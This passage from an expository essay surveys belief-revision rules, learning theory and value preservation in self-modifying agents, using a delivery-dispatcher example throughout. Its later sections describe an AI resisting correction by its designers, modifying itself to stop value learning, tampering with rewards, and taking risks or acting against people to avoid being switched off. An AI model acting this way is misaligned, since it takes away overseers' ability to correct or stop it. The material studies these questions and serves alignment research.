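- (K∗φ)∗ψ = K∗(φ∧ψ) otherwise.

So two successive changes always have the same effect as a single change, made either by the later message alone or by both messages together. The observer keeps both "red" and "not a bird" because they don't counteract each other. "Not French" and "not Flemish" do counteract each other, because an agent that accepts one of them concludes that the other is false. Restrained revision therefore gives the same odd answer about Barney as natural revision. Booth and Meyer don't claim that their rule is right everywhere, and they call for a principled way to choose a rule for each context.

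### What happens to the original values

The stubbornness in the Barney case can also be a safeguard. Booth and Meyer prove that under restrained revision, all of the agent's original beliefs survive a sequence of messages if no single message contradicts the original set. This holds for sequences of any length, even when the messages contradict one another. Natural revision gives the same guarantee. The situations that fit the original set start out below all others, and a message that fits some of them only rearranges them among themselves. Lexicographic revision lacks this guarantee, since it gives up "French or Flemish".

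Natural revision therefore looks better than the red bird suggests if an agent wants to preserve the commitments it started with, because the observer lost a belief learned along the way. But the guarantee ends once a message contradicts the original set, and after that the losses can add up without limit. Liberatore proves that under each of the three rules, for any ranking, some sequence of messages will completely reverse it.

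Four messages are enough to reverse the order of the dispatcher's five ranks. Suppose the first message says that one of the situations at rank 1 is the true account of what binds the dispatcher, and the next three say the same of the situations originally at ranks 2, 3 and 4. Each message moves its group to the bottom, the most acceptable position, and leaves the rest in order. This is the smallest change to the ranking that lets the dispatcher accept the message. After all four, "not p, not h, not t" is the most acceptable situation and "p, h, t" the least.

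No single revision that satisfies DP1 and DP2 could have done this. Such a revision divides the situations into those that fit the message and those that don't, and keeps the old order within each group. With three or more ranks, at least one group contains situations from different ranks, so the revision can't reverse their order. Unless the dispatcher replaces the ranking outright, it can reverse its priorities only in a series of steps.

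Some changes are also irreversible. Liberatore shows that none of the three rules can put two situations back on the same rank after a message has separated them. The dispatcher originally placed "only promises fail" and "only truth fails" both at rank 1. Under natural revision, the flooded road separates them, and the owner's message about promises then brings back p, h and t. The dispatcher has regained all its original commitments, but "only promises fail" now ranks below "only truth fails", so it will give up promises more readily than truth. Further messages could reverse that preference, but they could not make the two situations equal again.

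## Can an agent that always changes as little as possible still correct its errors?

An agent that always changes as little as possible can sometimes correct its errors, depending on how many possibilities it considers, what it can observe and whether its observations are ever wrong. We can use the postulates to judge a revision by comparing the agent's beliefs before and after. We can also judge a rule by whether an agent that follows it will end up believing the truth in the long run. In *Kevin Kelly*, a research summary from Carnegie Mellon University, the philosopher Kevin Kelly finds it astounding that nobody had asked this about the rules of belief revision.

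The test comes from formal learning theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory*, this field studies how an agent should use observations to reach correct and informative conclusions. Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets (2019), in *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision*, define the test as follows. The agent starts with a set of possible situations, one of which is the true one, and receives an endless stream of observations. The stream is *sound* if every observation in it is true, and *complete* if every true observation turns up sooner or later. A method *identifies* a situation s if, on every sound and complete stream for s, there is some stage n after which the agent always believes that s is the true situation:

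belief after k observations = {s}, for every k ≥ n.

The agent doesn't have to know that it has reached this stage. A problem is *learnable* if some method identifies every situation in it. A revision rule is *universal* if it can solve every learnable problem, given a suitable starting ranking.

### Predicting the future and remembering the past

Kelly (1998) analysed rules for revising beliefs by Spohn, Boutilier, Darwiche and Pearl, and others, and found that what an agent can learn depends sharply on the details of its rule. As Baltag and Smets (2011) describe Kelly's setting, the agent tries to learn the future of an infinite series. Kelly showed that strict forms of minimal change can lead to *inductive amnesia*, where an agent can predict the future only if it can't remember the past.

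A simple case shows how this can happen under natural revision, which is Boutilier's rule. Suppose the delivery dispatcher gets one report a day about the coast road. It knows that the road is flooded on day 1 and will either stay flooded forever or dry out on some later day and stay dry. In fact, the road dries out on day 5. Consider two starting rankings:

- *All possibilities share rank 0.* Each report of flooding pushes one possible date out of the lowest rank. On day 5, the only possibility left there that fits a dry road is "dries out on day 5", so the dispatcher gets the whole history right. But if the flood had been permanent, the dispatcher would never have concluded this, because infinitely many later dates would always have remained possible.
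- *"Flooded forever" is at rank 0 and every other possibility is at rank 1.* The dispatcher now predicts permanent flooding from the start. The reports on days 2 to 4 only confirm what it believes, so natural revision changes nothing. On day 5, four possibilities at rank 1 fit a dry road, namely that it dried out on day 2, 3, 4 or 5. The dispatcher correctly expects the road to stay dry, but it no longer knows whether the road was flooded on days 2 to 4, and no later report will tell it.

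Other ordinary rankings don't solve the problem. The dispatcher can conclude that the flood is permanent only once "flooded forever" is alone at the bottom of the ranking. After that, reports of flooding don't change the ranking, so the dispatcher can date the end of the flood correctly only if each later date already ranks below all the earlier ones. An ordinary ranking can't contain such a series, because the series has no lowest member.

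*Conditioning* avoids the problem by permanently deleting every situation that doesn't fit an observation. With the second ranking, the reports on days 2 to 4 delete three dates, and the report on day 5 deletes everything except "dries out on day 5". Lexicographic revision gives the same answer without deleting anything.

### Learning what the owner cares about

Baltag and colleagues prove that conditioning and lexicographic revision are universal, but natural revision, which they call minimal revision, is not. Their counterexample has only three situations. In a version for the dispatcher, these are that its owner cares only about punctuality, only about safety, or about both. The dispatcher learns which is true only from complaints. A complaint about a late parcel shows that the owner cares about punctuality, and one about dangerous driving shows that the owner cares about safety, but the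 owner never says what doesn't matter.

If the owner cares only about punctuality, no complaint will ever rule out "both". The dispatcher can therefore settle on "punctuality" only if it ranks "punctuality" below "both" from the start, and the same goes for "safety". Now suppose the owner cares about both.

| Latest complaint | Natural revision | Lexicographic revision |
|---|---|---|
| none | punctuality, safety < both | punctuality, safety < both |
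| late parcel | punctuality < safety < both | punctuality < both < safety |
| dangerous driving | safety < punctuality < both | both < safety < punctuality |
| late parcel | punctuality < safety < both | both < punctuality < safety |

Under natural revision, the dispatcher always thinks the owner cares only about the subject of the latest complaint. Under lexicographic revision, it forms the correct belief at the second complaint and keeps it. So the rule that changes the ranking least at each step can make an agent keep changing its mind forever, while a more drastic rule lets it settle.

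The proof that the other two rules are universal uses what learning theorists call a *tell-tale*. A tell-tale for a situation s is a finite set of observations, all true in s, after which the agent can safely guess s. Other situations may fit the same observations, but each would eventually produce an observation that is impossible in s. For example, a complaint about lateness is a tell-tale for "punctuality", because if the owner also cares about safety, a complaint about safety will eventually come. Baltag and colleagues show that every learnable problem has a tell-tale for each situation, and that the situations can be ranked so that s is below every other situation that fits its tell-tale. Once those observations have arrived, s is the lowest situation that fits them all.

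The result depends on having the right starting ranking, and sometimes that ranking has no most plausible option. Suppose an agent has to learn a whole number and every observation is an upper limit, such as "at most 9" or "at most 6". The agent will eventually observe the exact limit, so it should always guess the largest number not yet ruled out. To do this by revising a ranking, it must start by finding each number more plausible than all smaller ones, which leaves no number as the most plausible. An agent with an ordinary ranking starts with some favourite, say 4. If the true number is 7, every observation also fits 4, so the agent has no reason to change its guess. Baltag and colleagues conclude that no AGM-style rule is universal with ordinary rankings. If the agent can also observe that something is false, however, ordinary rankings are enough for conditioning and lexicographic revision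 to be universal.

### Where natural revision succeeds

*Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (Baccini, Christoff and colleagues, 2025) shows that natural revision does solve a large class of problems, called *finitely identifiable* problems. In these, every situation has a finite set of observations that fit no other situation, so an agent could wait until it was certain and then give a single answer.

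Natural revision succeeds here if all situations start at the same rank. The true situation fits every observation, so it never leaves the lowest rank. Each rival drops out once an observation contradicts it, and the finite set eventually rules out all of them. The first dispatcher on the flooded road worked this way. This method would have failed on a permanent flood because no finite number of reports can show that a flood is permanent.

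It follows that natural revision can solve any problem with finitely many situations if the agent can observe both that something is true and that it is false. This rules out any finite counterexample, including one with four situations that Baltag and colleagues had offered. The agent in their example can't observe that anything is false. Baccini and colleagues still accept from earlier work that natural revision can fail when there are infinitely many situations.

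The starting ranking matters in finite problems too. Baccini and colleagues prove that natural revision succeeds from a given ranking exactly when every situation meets two conditions. First, some observation must bring the situation to the bottom. Second, if that observation also brings down an equally ranked rival, another observation must bring down the situation without the rival. In the complaint example, "both" fails the first condition because each complaint brings down some other situation.

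These guarantees assume that no observation is ever wrong. Baltag and colleagues also consider *fair* streams, which contain finitely many errors, each later corrected. Conditioning fails on these, because one false report can delete the true situation for good. Lexicographic revision still succeeds if the agent can observe the negation of any claim it can observe. When an agent receives a false message and later its negation, it ends up with the same ranking as if it had never received the false message, whatever came in between.

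Natural revision can fail on a fair stream with only four situations. In an example adapted from Baccini and colleagues, the coast road is open and the inland road is closed. The dispatcher starts with no opinion and hears two false reports, first that the inland road is open and then that the coast road is closed. It then hears that the coast road is open and, from then on, only that the inland road is closed. The first report that the inland road is closed moves two situations to the bottom together, "only the coast road is open" and "neither road is open". The dispatcher has received a correction about each road but never regains a view on the coast road.

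One more report about the coast road would have solved the problem, but repetition doesn't always help. Here is a longer stream of reports about the same roads, under natural revision. "Coast" means that only the coast road is open, which is true.

| Report | True? | Ranking afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| none | | both, coast, inland, neither |
| inland road open | no | both, inland < coast, neither |
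| coast road open | yes | both < inland < coast, neither |
| inland road closed | yes | coast, neither < both < inland |
| coast road closed | no | neither < coast < both < inland |
| inland road open | no | both < neither < coast < inland |
| inland road closed | yes | neither < both < coast < inland |
| coast road open | yes | both < neither < coast < inland |

If the last two reports now alternate forever, the last two rankings do too. Every report is true, but the dispatcher keeps switching between two false beliefs, because each report fits one of them and natural revision changes the ranking no more than the report requires.

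### Which rankings can a rule reach?

Learning theory asks where a particular stream of observations takes an agent. Liberatore asks whether any sequence of messages at all could take it from one ranking to another, and calls a rule's answers its *abilities*. A rule is:

- *learnable* if it can turn the flat ranking, where all situations are equal, into any other
- *damascan* if it can reverse any ranking completely
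- *equating* if it can put any two situations on the same rank
- *amnesic* if it can turn any ranking into the flat one (unlike Rott's amnesic revision, which concerns beliefs after a single message)
- *plastic* if it can turn any ranking into any other except the flat one

| Ability | Natural, lexicographic and restrained | Full meet | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable | yes | no | yes |
| Damascan | yes | no | yes |
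| Equating | no | yes | yes |
| Amnesic | no | no | no |
| Plastic | no | no | yes |

Natural, lexicographic and restrained revision can split a rank but never merge two, so they can't make unequal situations equal. Full meet revision, applied to rankings, puts the lowest situations that fit the message at the bottom and all others on one rank above. This can merge ranks, but it leaves at most two, so it can't reverse a ranking with three or more.

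Full meet revision can therefore restore the dispatcher's original tie between "only promises fail" and "only truth fails". If a message says that promises, safety and truth all bind the dispatcher, that situation goes to the bottom and the other seven share the next rank. But the dispatcher also loses the extra weight it gave to bystanders. Liberatore notes that lexicographic and full meet revision together are plastic, since each can do what the other can't.

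*Severe revision* is plastic by itself. It brings down the same situations as natural revision, but it also erases the differences among the situations they overtake. In Liberatore's proof that it can reach almost any ranking, the revisions first remove the old beliefs and then build the new ones, even when the old and new rankings hardly differ. Liberatore leaves open whether this is only a mathematical trick or whether long-held beliefs really are easier to wipe out and replace than to change gradually.

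None of these rules can return an agent to complete ignorance, and neither can any other rule under which the agent always accepts the message and ignores tautologies. Complete ignorance is a flat ranking, with every situation at the bottom. If a message produces a flat ranking, it must be true in every situation, because the agent accepts it, so it is a tautology. But a tautology changes nothing, so the ranking must already have been flat.

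An agent that can reach the right ranking may not receive evidence that leads it there. Under natural revision, a single message saying "the owner cares about both" would have corrected the dispatcher, but it received only complaints about one thing at a time.

### If values can't be wrong

The learning theorems assume that one situation is the true one and that observations are evidence for it, but Quine doubted that ethics has any such evidence. For someone who wants only stability, the original values are the standard, and the agent has nothing else to converge on. Natural revision then has an advantage because, as Baltag and colleagues point out, it leaves the whole ranking unchanged when the agent already accepts a message, whereas lexicographic revision may not. If an owner reminds the dispatcher to keep its promises, the reminder does no harm under natural revision, but lexicographic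 revision puts promises above the safety of bystanders.

Even so, an agent with fixed values has to learn what they require. If the dispatcher's one basic value is to serve its owner's interests, it must learn what those interests are, so the complaint example applies directly. It also needs to know which roads are dangerous. Poor learning can therefore make an agent act against values it has preserved perfectly. The agent could perhaps use natural revision for its basic values and lexicographic revision for everything else, if it can tell them apart.

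Others will think the values themselves can be mistaken, for instance because a designer ranked them badly or the agent accepted a bad instruction. If they are, the agent needs a way to undo the mistake. Lexicographic revision can remove every trace of a bad instruction, but only if someone later gives the opposite instruction.

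## Would a rational agent let its own values drift?

The rules of belief revision require an agent to accept every message it receives, but in decision theory the agent can accept or refuse a change to its values, and it chooses based on what it wants now. On the simplest version of this view, a rational agent would almost never let its values change.

Omohundro (2009) argues in *AGI-08 Talk* that an agent that changes its own software changes everything it does afterwards. A faster algorithm helps for the rest of the agent's existence, but a slightly altered goal does damage for just as long. Suppose an arsonist tries to persuade an agent that loves books to adopt the goal of burning them. If the agent agreed, its later versions would work against everything it wants today, so it has a strong reason to refuse. This reason doesn't depend on books being good, since an agent that wanted to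 burn them would have the same reason to refuse a love of reading.

Omohundro still expects agents to improve themselves, but only after they have studied their own design and worked out exactly what their goals are. If designers left a goal implicit in an algorithm, an agent that expects its later versions to modify themselves too has to make that goal explicit, or those versions won't know what to preserve.

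The argument applies to small changes as well as large ones. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) expects a chess robot to resist being changed to value checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

As an exception, a rational agent might sometimes give up part of its values because the change serves the values it has now. It might add a desire for revenge to its utility function and show this to its rivals, because a rival that expects retaliation is less likely to attack. An agent that has become very poor might let a marketer pay it to start promoting a product. A defeated military system might accept new goals that keep some of its old ones, if the alternative is destruction.

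### Three ways to value the future

Omohundro's argument assumes that the agent can predict what it will do after a change, and that it judges the result by its present goal. Everitt and colleagues show what goes wrong when either assumption fails. In their model, the agent chooses an ordinary action at every step, and also chooses the policy or utility function that it will use at the next step. They compare three kinds of agent:

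| Agent | Judges future events by | Expects its future actions to follow | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have by then | either policy (the result is the same) | it cares only about its own survival |
| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy | it damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | its present utility function | the policy it will have by then | it resists correction |

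The hedonistic agent wants to be satisfied later, by whatever standard it then has. The chess agent that found a way to fix its own utility at 1 is an example. After that change it can expect a total of

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ),

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later steps count for less. No total can be higher, so no way of playing chess can beat the change.

The ignorant agent judges by the right standard but doesn't see that a modification will affect what it does. It rates two plans equally if they differ only in the policy it adopts next, even if one of those policies is disastrous. Everitt and colleagues say a Mars rover modifies itself when it drives into a rock and damages its computer, and an ignorant agent has no reason to avoid that kind of modification.

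The realistic agent avoids both mistakes. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will do as well as the original would have done in the same situation, judged by the original utility function. Suppose the current version acts optimally and considers a successor that would choose badly after some possible observation. Switching to that successor would lower expected utility and keeping the present policy would not, so an optimal agent rejects the successor. Any successor it does accept also acts optimally, so the same argument applies at the next step. A realistic chess agent would leave its utility function alone, because a later self that was satisfied with every move would win fewer games.

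This theorem protects the quality of the agent's choices but doesn't limit how much the agent changes. The agent may replace its whole program with a faster one that would choose equally well. It may also lose values that never affect its choices. A dispatcher that never takes medical deliveries could adopt a policy of handling medicine recklessly, because it would never have to apply that policy.

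The model leaves out most of Omohundro's exceptions because it assumes that nothing outside the agent responds to a modification. Nobody can pay the agent to change its goals, and no opponent will back down because the agent has acquired a desire for revenge.

Preserving the original utility function is also a problem if that function is wrong. A realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct it. If the designers planned for it to learn its values gradually, by changing its utility function as it gained experience, it will want to modify itself to stop learning. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess agent tampering with the chess program to receive rewards for games it hasn't won.

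### What a small imperfection can cost

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent always finds the best available action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, drop this assumption. They study *ε-optimizers*, agents whose choices may have an expected total up to ε below the best possible. If a self-modifying agent meets this standard at the first step, then from step t onwards its expected loss, compared with going back to its original policy, is at most

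min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ)).

No agent could lose more than the second term, since that is the highest total available. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, it equals 10.

| Step | Largest expected loss from that step onwards |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.03 |
| 25 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 1.7 |
| 66 | 9.4 |
| 67 and later | 10 |

If ε is 0, the limit is 0 at every step, which is essentially Everitt and colleagues' theorem again.

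The growth comes from discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1)δ when valued at step 1. The agent was within ε of the best total at the start, so γ^(t−1)δ can't exceed ε, which means δ can't exceed ε/γ^(t−1). A point of utility at step 50 is worth less than 0.006 at step 1. The agent can therefore accept a plan that loses 1.7 points from step 50 on and still be within 0.01 of the best total.

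Tětek and colleagues give an example in which the loss comes close to this limit. Applied to the dispatcher, the example awards 1 point for each day of safe deliveries and 0 for any other day. Each day the dispatcher adopts a new policy for the next. The policies work perfectly for 66 days and do nothing useful from day 67 on. On day 1, everything after day 66 is worth less than 0.01 points in total, so the plan counts as nearly optimal. By day 67, the days ahead could be worth 10 points, and the dispatcher loses all of them.

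Small errors do not compound with every change in this example, though the formula could be read that way. If each new version also came within 0.01 of the best total, judged from its own day, the loss would never exceed 0.01. The dispatcher's later versions fall far short of that. By day 60, continuing with the plan loses 4.8 of the 10 points available.

Tětek and colleagues contrast this with agents that can't modify themselves, whose loss stays within ε. But the contrast depends on assuming that an agent with a fixed policy is nearly optimal in every situation, not just at the start. A fixed policy of giving up on day 67 would look just as good on day 1 and end just as badly.

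How much the result matters depends on why the agent discounts the future. If its designers care as little about day 67 as the discount implies, they have lost only 0.01. If they added the discount because planning far ahead takes too much computation, and they care as much about day 67 as about day 1, the loss is serious. A higher discount factor makes the limit grow more slowly. With γ = 0.99 and the same ε, the limit doesn't reach its ceiling, now 100, until step 918.

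The limit also holds only on average over what the agent may observe. Suppose the dispatcher plans to give up on day 2 if a one-in-a-thousand event occurs on day 1. If it does, the dispatcher loses everything after the first day, although the plan looked nearly perfect beforehand. These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent will do so badly.

Other agents always find the best action given their beliefs and values, but have a slightly wrong utility function, misjudge how likely events are, or discount the future too steeply. For these agents, however, Tětek and colleagues prove that the ability to self-modify does not increase the worst-case loss, and the limit on that loss is the same at every step.

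| Error | Limit on the loss | With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of each step off by up to ε | 2ε/(1−γ) | 0.2 |
| Probabilities off by up to ε | 2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε)) | 1.65 |

An agent that uses a discount factor of 0.9 when 0.95 would be correct can lose about 8.5 points out of a possible 20. A constant loss can therefore be large, and even the 0.2 in the table exceeds the limit for the ε-optimizer during the first 29 steps. The losses stay constant because the agent never makes a change that looks worse by its own standards. If its utility function is slightly wrong, the agent preserves the error along with the rest of the function.

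None of this favours small edits over large ones. The model lets the agent make any modification at any step, so t counts how long the agent has been running and how many chances it has had to change. An agent that changes nothing for 66 days and then rewrites itself completely on day 67 faces the same limit as one that has changed a little every day. In the dispatcher's case, a single modification on day 1, to the policy that counts the days, could even replace all the daily ones.

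### Gandhi and the pills

A series of choices can also go wrong without discounting. In a story by the writer Scott Alexander, somebody offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. Gandhi doesn't want people to die, so he refuses. The next offer is a million dollars for a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to kill. A 99% pacifist is still very unlikely to hurt anyone, and Gandhi could give the money to charity, so he accepts.

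Then the same offer comes again. The original Gandhi might want to stop at five pills, but a Gandhi who has taken five and cares slightly less about pacifism decides whether to take the sixth. If every version is willing to take five more, Gandhi keeps accepting until he kills everyone he meets in the streets of Delhi. His answer to the first offer shows that the original Gandhi would have refused that result at any price.

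This is probably the best argument that gradual change can preserve less than a single rewrite, because Gandhi judged most of the small pills using values that earlier pills had already weakened.

But Gandhi also makes a mistake that a realistic agent wouldn't make. He is right to judge each pill by his present values, but like the ignorant agent, he expects his later self to stop where he would stop today. If he foresaw that one pill would lead to all the others, he would refuse the first.

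Foresight wouldn't always make him refuse, though. Suppose there are exactly 100 pills and the offers end as soon as he declines one. Each version of Gandhi would like to end up one to five pills further on, but would rather stop than go beyond five. Each can also predict what the later versions will do.

- A Gandhi who has taken 95 pills or more will take all the rest.
- A Gandhi who has taken 94 knows that one more pill leads to 100, which is six away, so he stops.
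- A Gandhi who has taken 88 knows that one more leads to 94, so he stops too.

Counting back in sixes gives 4 as the lowest of these stopping points, so the original Gandhi can take four pills, collect four million dollars and trust himself to stop. With 102 pills, the stopping points would move to 96, 90 and so on down to 0, and he would have to refuse even the first pill. This reasoning takes more foresight about the distant future than a real agent can reasonably expect to have. A Gandhi with less foresight could protect himself by swearing in advance to stop at five pills.

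Everitt and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover the Gandhi story, because the money is paid in response to the modification. Gandhi was right, by his original values, to want the first few pills, since a rule against every change would have cost his charity several million dollars.

### An unbroken chain can lead anywhere

The murderer in Delhi is still linked to the original Gandhi by a series of people who each closely resemble the one before. The philosopher Derek Parfit drew a distinction that fits this case. Two stages of a life are *psychologically connected* if there are direct links between them, such as remembering what happened to the earlier person or doing what the earlier person intended (course notes, *PHI 350 Parfit*). They are *psychologically continuous* if a chain of connected stages runs from one to the other.

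Thomas Reid's objection to John Locke's theory of personal identity, quoted in *Parfit on theories of personal identity*, shows the difference. A boy is flogged at school, later captures an enemy flag as a young officer, and eventually becomes a general. The officer remembers the flogging, and the general remembers capturing the flag but not the flogging. The general is therefore continuous with the boy, although no direct memory connects them.

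According to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, Parfit thought that connectedness matters more for survival than continuity does. That seems even more plausible for values. Any series of small enough revisions is continuous, even one that turns a pacifist into a murderer, but the original values survive only if the last version resembles the first.

An agent can change little at each revision and still end up with very different values. Suppose it has 100 commitments, and each of 100 revisions replaces one picked at random. Each version shares at least 99 commitments with the one before it, but on average only about 37 of the original commitments survive. A single rewrite that kept 95 would preserve far more of them.

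Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, also argues that a past commitment may bind a person less when only weak connections remain to the self who made it. If so, a promise to prevent drift weakens as the drift goes on. Gandhi's oath is less vulnerable to this than most because it has to hold at the fifth pill, when he is still almost the person who swore it.

### Would an AI refuse to improve itself?

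Many forecasts of danger from AI assume that a system able to improve itself will do so, since greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that such a system would often have good reason not to. People fear highly capable AI because it could have any goal, would probably seek power and resources whatever its goal was, and is hard to align, meaning that its makers can't reliably give it the goals they want. An AI that is about to build a better AI, or become one, faces the same risks. Salib uses words like "want" and "fear" only as shorthand for how an AI would act.

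An AI that copies its goal into a new version of itself may create a competitor. Salib considers an AI trained to make paperclips. The objective function used in training probably rewards it only for the paperclips it makes itself. If it gives a separate successor a copy of that function, the successor is rewarded only for its own paperclips, and the two compete for the same steel.

The AI could avoid this by retraining itself, or by giving its successor the same objective function. But a trained system doesn't necessarily pursue what its training rewarded. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers then gave the agent twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need.

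In the same way, the paperclip AI may have come to value bending metal because bending earned it rewards. An improved version might discover that casting is more efficient and come to value casting. This is progress as measured by the objective function, but the first AI wanted metal bent and will see its successor as a failure.

To pass on its real goal, the AI would have to find that goal among billions of parameters, and Salib wrote in 2024 that nobody knew how to do this. Omohundro's agents, by contrast, make their goals explicit before they change anything. Everitt and colleagues' theorem does not apply to Salib's AI, because the theorem assumes that an agent knows what each modification will do.

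Salib argues that whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and aligning an improved version with its own goals. If it can align its successors before it can improve itself, it has no reason to wait. If it recognises the risk first, it will put off improvement until it has solved alignment. Salib thinks recognising the risk comes first, then self-improvement, then alignment, because most people can understand the risk, few can advance AI, and nobody had solved alignment when he wrote. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, could explain the risk but wasn't yet very good at machine-learning research.

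He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time once AI reaches roughly human ability, at least if the AIs have any say in it. That condition makes the prediction hard to test, because human developers can keep improving AI even if the AIs would choose otherwise.

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, takes the opposite view, that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with whatever they want. Salib accepts that greater ability is useful, so the disagreement is about whether the gain is worth the risk. Suppose an AI expects to achieve 6 units of its goal if it stays as it is, 9 if it improves and keeps its goal, and none if it improves and its goal changes. It should improve itself if the chance of keeping its goal is more than two in three. The chance could easily be that high for some improvements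 but not others.

An AI also has more reason to risk changing its values when staying the same is dangerous. If people are about to switch it off, it will achieve nothing as it is, so even a small chance of passing on its goal is worth taking. Omohundro's defeated military system reasons this way. Competition between AIs could have a similar effect, since an AI that holds back from changing itself may lose to one that doesn't. Salib thinks AIs might be able to agree to hold back, because there would be few of them at first and they might be able to inspect one another's code.

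Another objection is that an AI could improve itself in many ways without changing its goals, such as by running on faster processors, making copies of itself or using better tools. Salib grants that faster hardware is relatively safe for the AI, but points out that the AI might need to build a chip factory, which people could notice. He adds that a much faster mind might develop new priorities, and that copies could become competitors if each valued only its own work. These replies are convincing for drastic upgrades but much less so for modest ones. An AI that adds a search engine, or runs a copy for an hour to finish one task, has little risk of changing its goals and may still become considerably more capable.

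An AI might also hope to make riskier changes safely by taking small steps and testing itself after each one. This works for faults that don't affect its goals, such as a loss of speed or accuracy. But if a step changes its goals, the version that runs the next test will judge by the new goals and have no reason to go back, unless it compares itself with a record of the original.

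## Which checks between changes stop small losses from adding up?

An agent that tests itself after every change can still lose its values gradually if it compares each version only with the one before. Suppose that its values are a point in space and that each edit moves the point by 0.01. If every edit goes in the same direction, 400 edits move the point a distance of 4. If the directions are random and independent of one another, most of the movement cancels out. The average squared distance is then the number of edits times the squared length of one edit, so the typical distance is

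√(400 × 0.01²) = 0.2.

Even a weak bias in the edits eventually outweighs their randomness. If the edits are random except for an average bias of 0.001 in one direction, the bias adds up to 0.4 after 400 edits, twice as much as the random part.

*Anchoring* means comparing each new version with the original as well as with the previous version. In the last row of the table, the agent rejects any edit that would leave its values more than 0.1 from the original.

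| Edits | Distance from the original after 100 edits | After 400 edits | Difference from the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one direction | 1 | 4 | 0.01 |
| Random | about 0.1 | about 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Random with a weak pull | about 0.14 | about 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Any of these, anchored | at most 0.1 | at most 0.1 | at most 0.01 |

An agent that checks only the last column can't tell the first three cases apart. Anchoring also makes up for insensitive tests. If a test can't detect differences smaller than 0.05, comparing each version with the previous one will never show a change, but comparing it with the original will show one by the fifth edit if the edits all go in the same direction.

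The size of the steps doesn't matter to an anchored agent. It would accept a single rewrite that moved its values by 0.08 but reject the eleventh small edit in a row in the same direction.

But anchoring requires a record of the original that the agent's edits can't change, and a measure of distance that covers everything worth preserving. Anchoring also rejects good changes. If the best values lie 0.3 from the original, the agent can't reach them unless someone moves the anchor. Frequent moves defeat the anchor's purpose, since an agent that resets it every 50 edits could travel 0.8 in 400 edits without breaking the rule.

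### A fixed stopping point

Another remedy is to set a limit in advance on the total change. If the limit is 0.1 and every step counts toward it, the agent has to stop after ten edits of 0.01, whatever their direction. This is stricter than anchoring, which lets edits in opposite directions cancel out.

In *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) use a budget of this kind for agents that change their own training procedure. They add up the step sizes of all the updates and stop training when the sum reaches a preset limit. Under standard assumptions, they prove that the expected gap between a model's error on new data and its error on training data is at most a constant times this sum divided by the number of training examples. The budget therefore limits overfitting, but they don't use it to protect values.

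A stopping point works reliably if someone else enforces it. Otherwise, the version of the agent that reaches it has to choose to stop, and its values have changed a little by then, as Gandhi's had by the fifth pill. Suppose the delivery dispatcher lets its vans pass schools at 20 km/h, and raises that speed by 1 km/h at each revision to make them more punctual. A decision to stop at 27 won't hold for long, because whatever justified going up to 27 will seem to justify 28. The legal limit of 30 is a better place to stop, because a dispatcher that breaks it has no equally obvious place to stop later.

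Suppose that when it reaches 30, the dispatcher rates stopping there at 10, going only slightly faster at 11 and ending up with no limit at all at 0. If q is the chance that breaking the limit once leads to having no limit, the dispatcher should stop when

10 > 11(1 − q),

which means when q is above about 9%. So it can keep to a stopping point even when it would like to go a little further, provided that it still dislikes where the slide ends and thinks that one exception could easily lead there. If earlier revisions have made it indifferent to speeding, the argument fails.

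In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2017), the computer scientist Bas Steunebrink argues that an AI's ethical values must stabilise before it can prevent people from switching it off. People can correct the AI until that point, after which only the AI can enforce its limits.

### Proof before change

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine takes a different approach, because it changes itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. As Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes it, the machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, its utility function and what its designers know about its environment. The search looks for a replacement program together with a proof that

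utility of switching now > utility of continuing as before.

Once the machine finds such a pair, it runs the replacement, which may rewrite everything, including the proof searcher. "Continuing as before" includes searching for better replacements, so the machine switches only if switching now is better than waiting. The proof must also account for every later change that the switch would make possible.

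The machine can even change its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better when measured by the old one, so it can't adopt a false one that would assign huge rewards. If its axioms are true and consistent, a series of accepted changes can't gradually reduce its expected utility as measured by its original utility function.

Schmidhuber's machine can make changes of any size, but he expects limited rewrites to be easier to justify in many cases. His example is an agent with an empty fridge at 8 pm, when the shops close at 8:30. It has no time to work out the best route, but it can prove that it should leave now and decide the details later. The example shows why small changes can be easier to justify, but not that they preserve values better.

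Proof also protects only what the utility function measures. If the highest reward in an environment comes from repeating one simple action, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. Schmidhuber also allows a looser rule, under which the machine makes a change if it is provably no worse. Anything that doesn't affect utility can then drift without limit.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

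A proof is hard to find when the new version will make decisions that the old one can't predict. The old version then has to trust the new one's reasoning in general, and a theorem by the logician Martin Löb makes that trust hard to justify.

Let T be a consistent formal theory that includes arithmetic, and write □P for "T proves P". Löb's theorem states that if T proves □P → P ("if T proves P, then P is true"), then T already proves P. The proof goes as follows:

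1. Gödel's methods supply a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → P.
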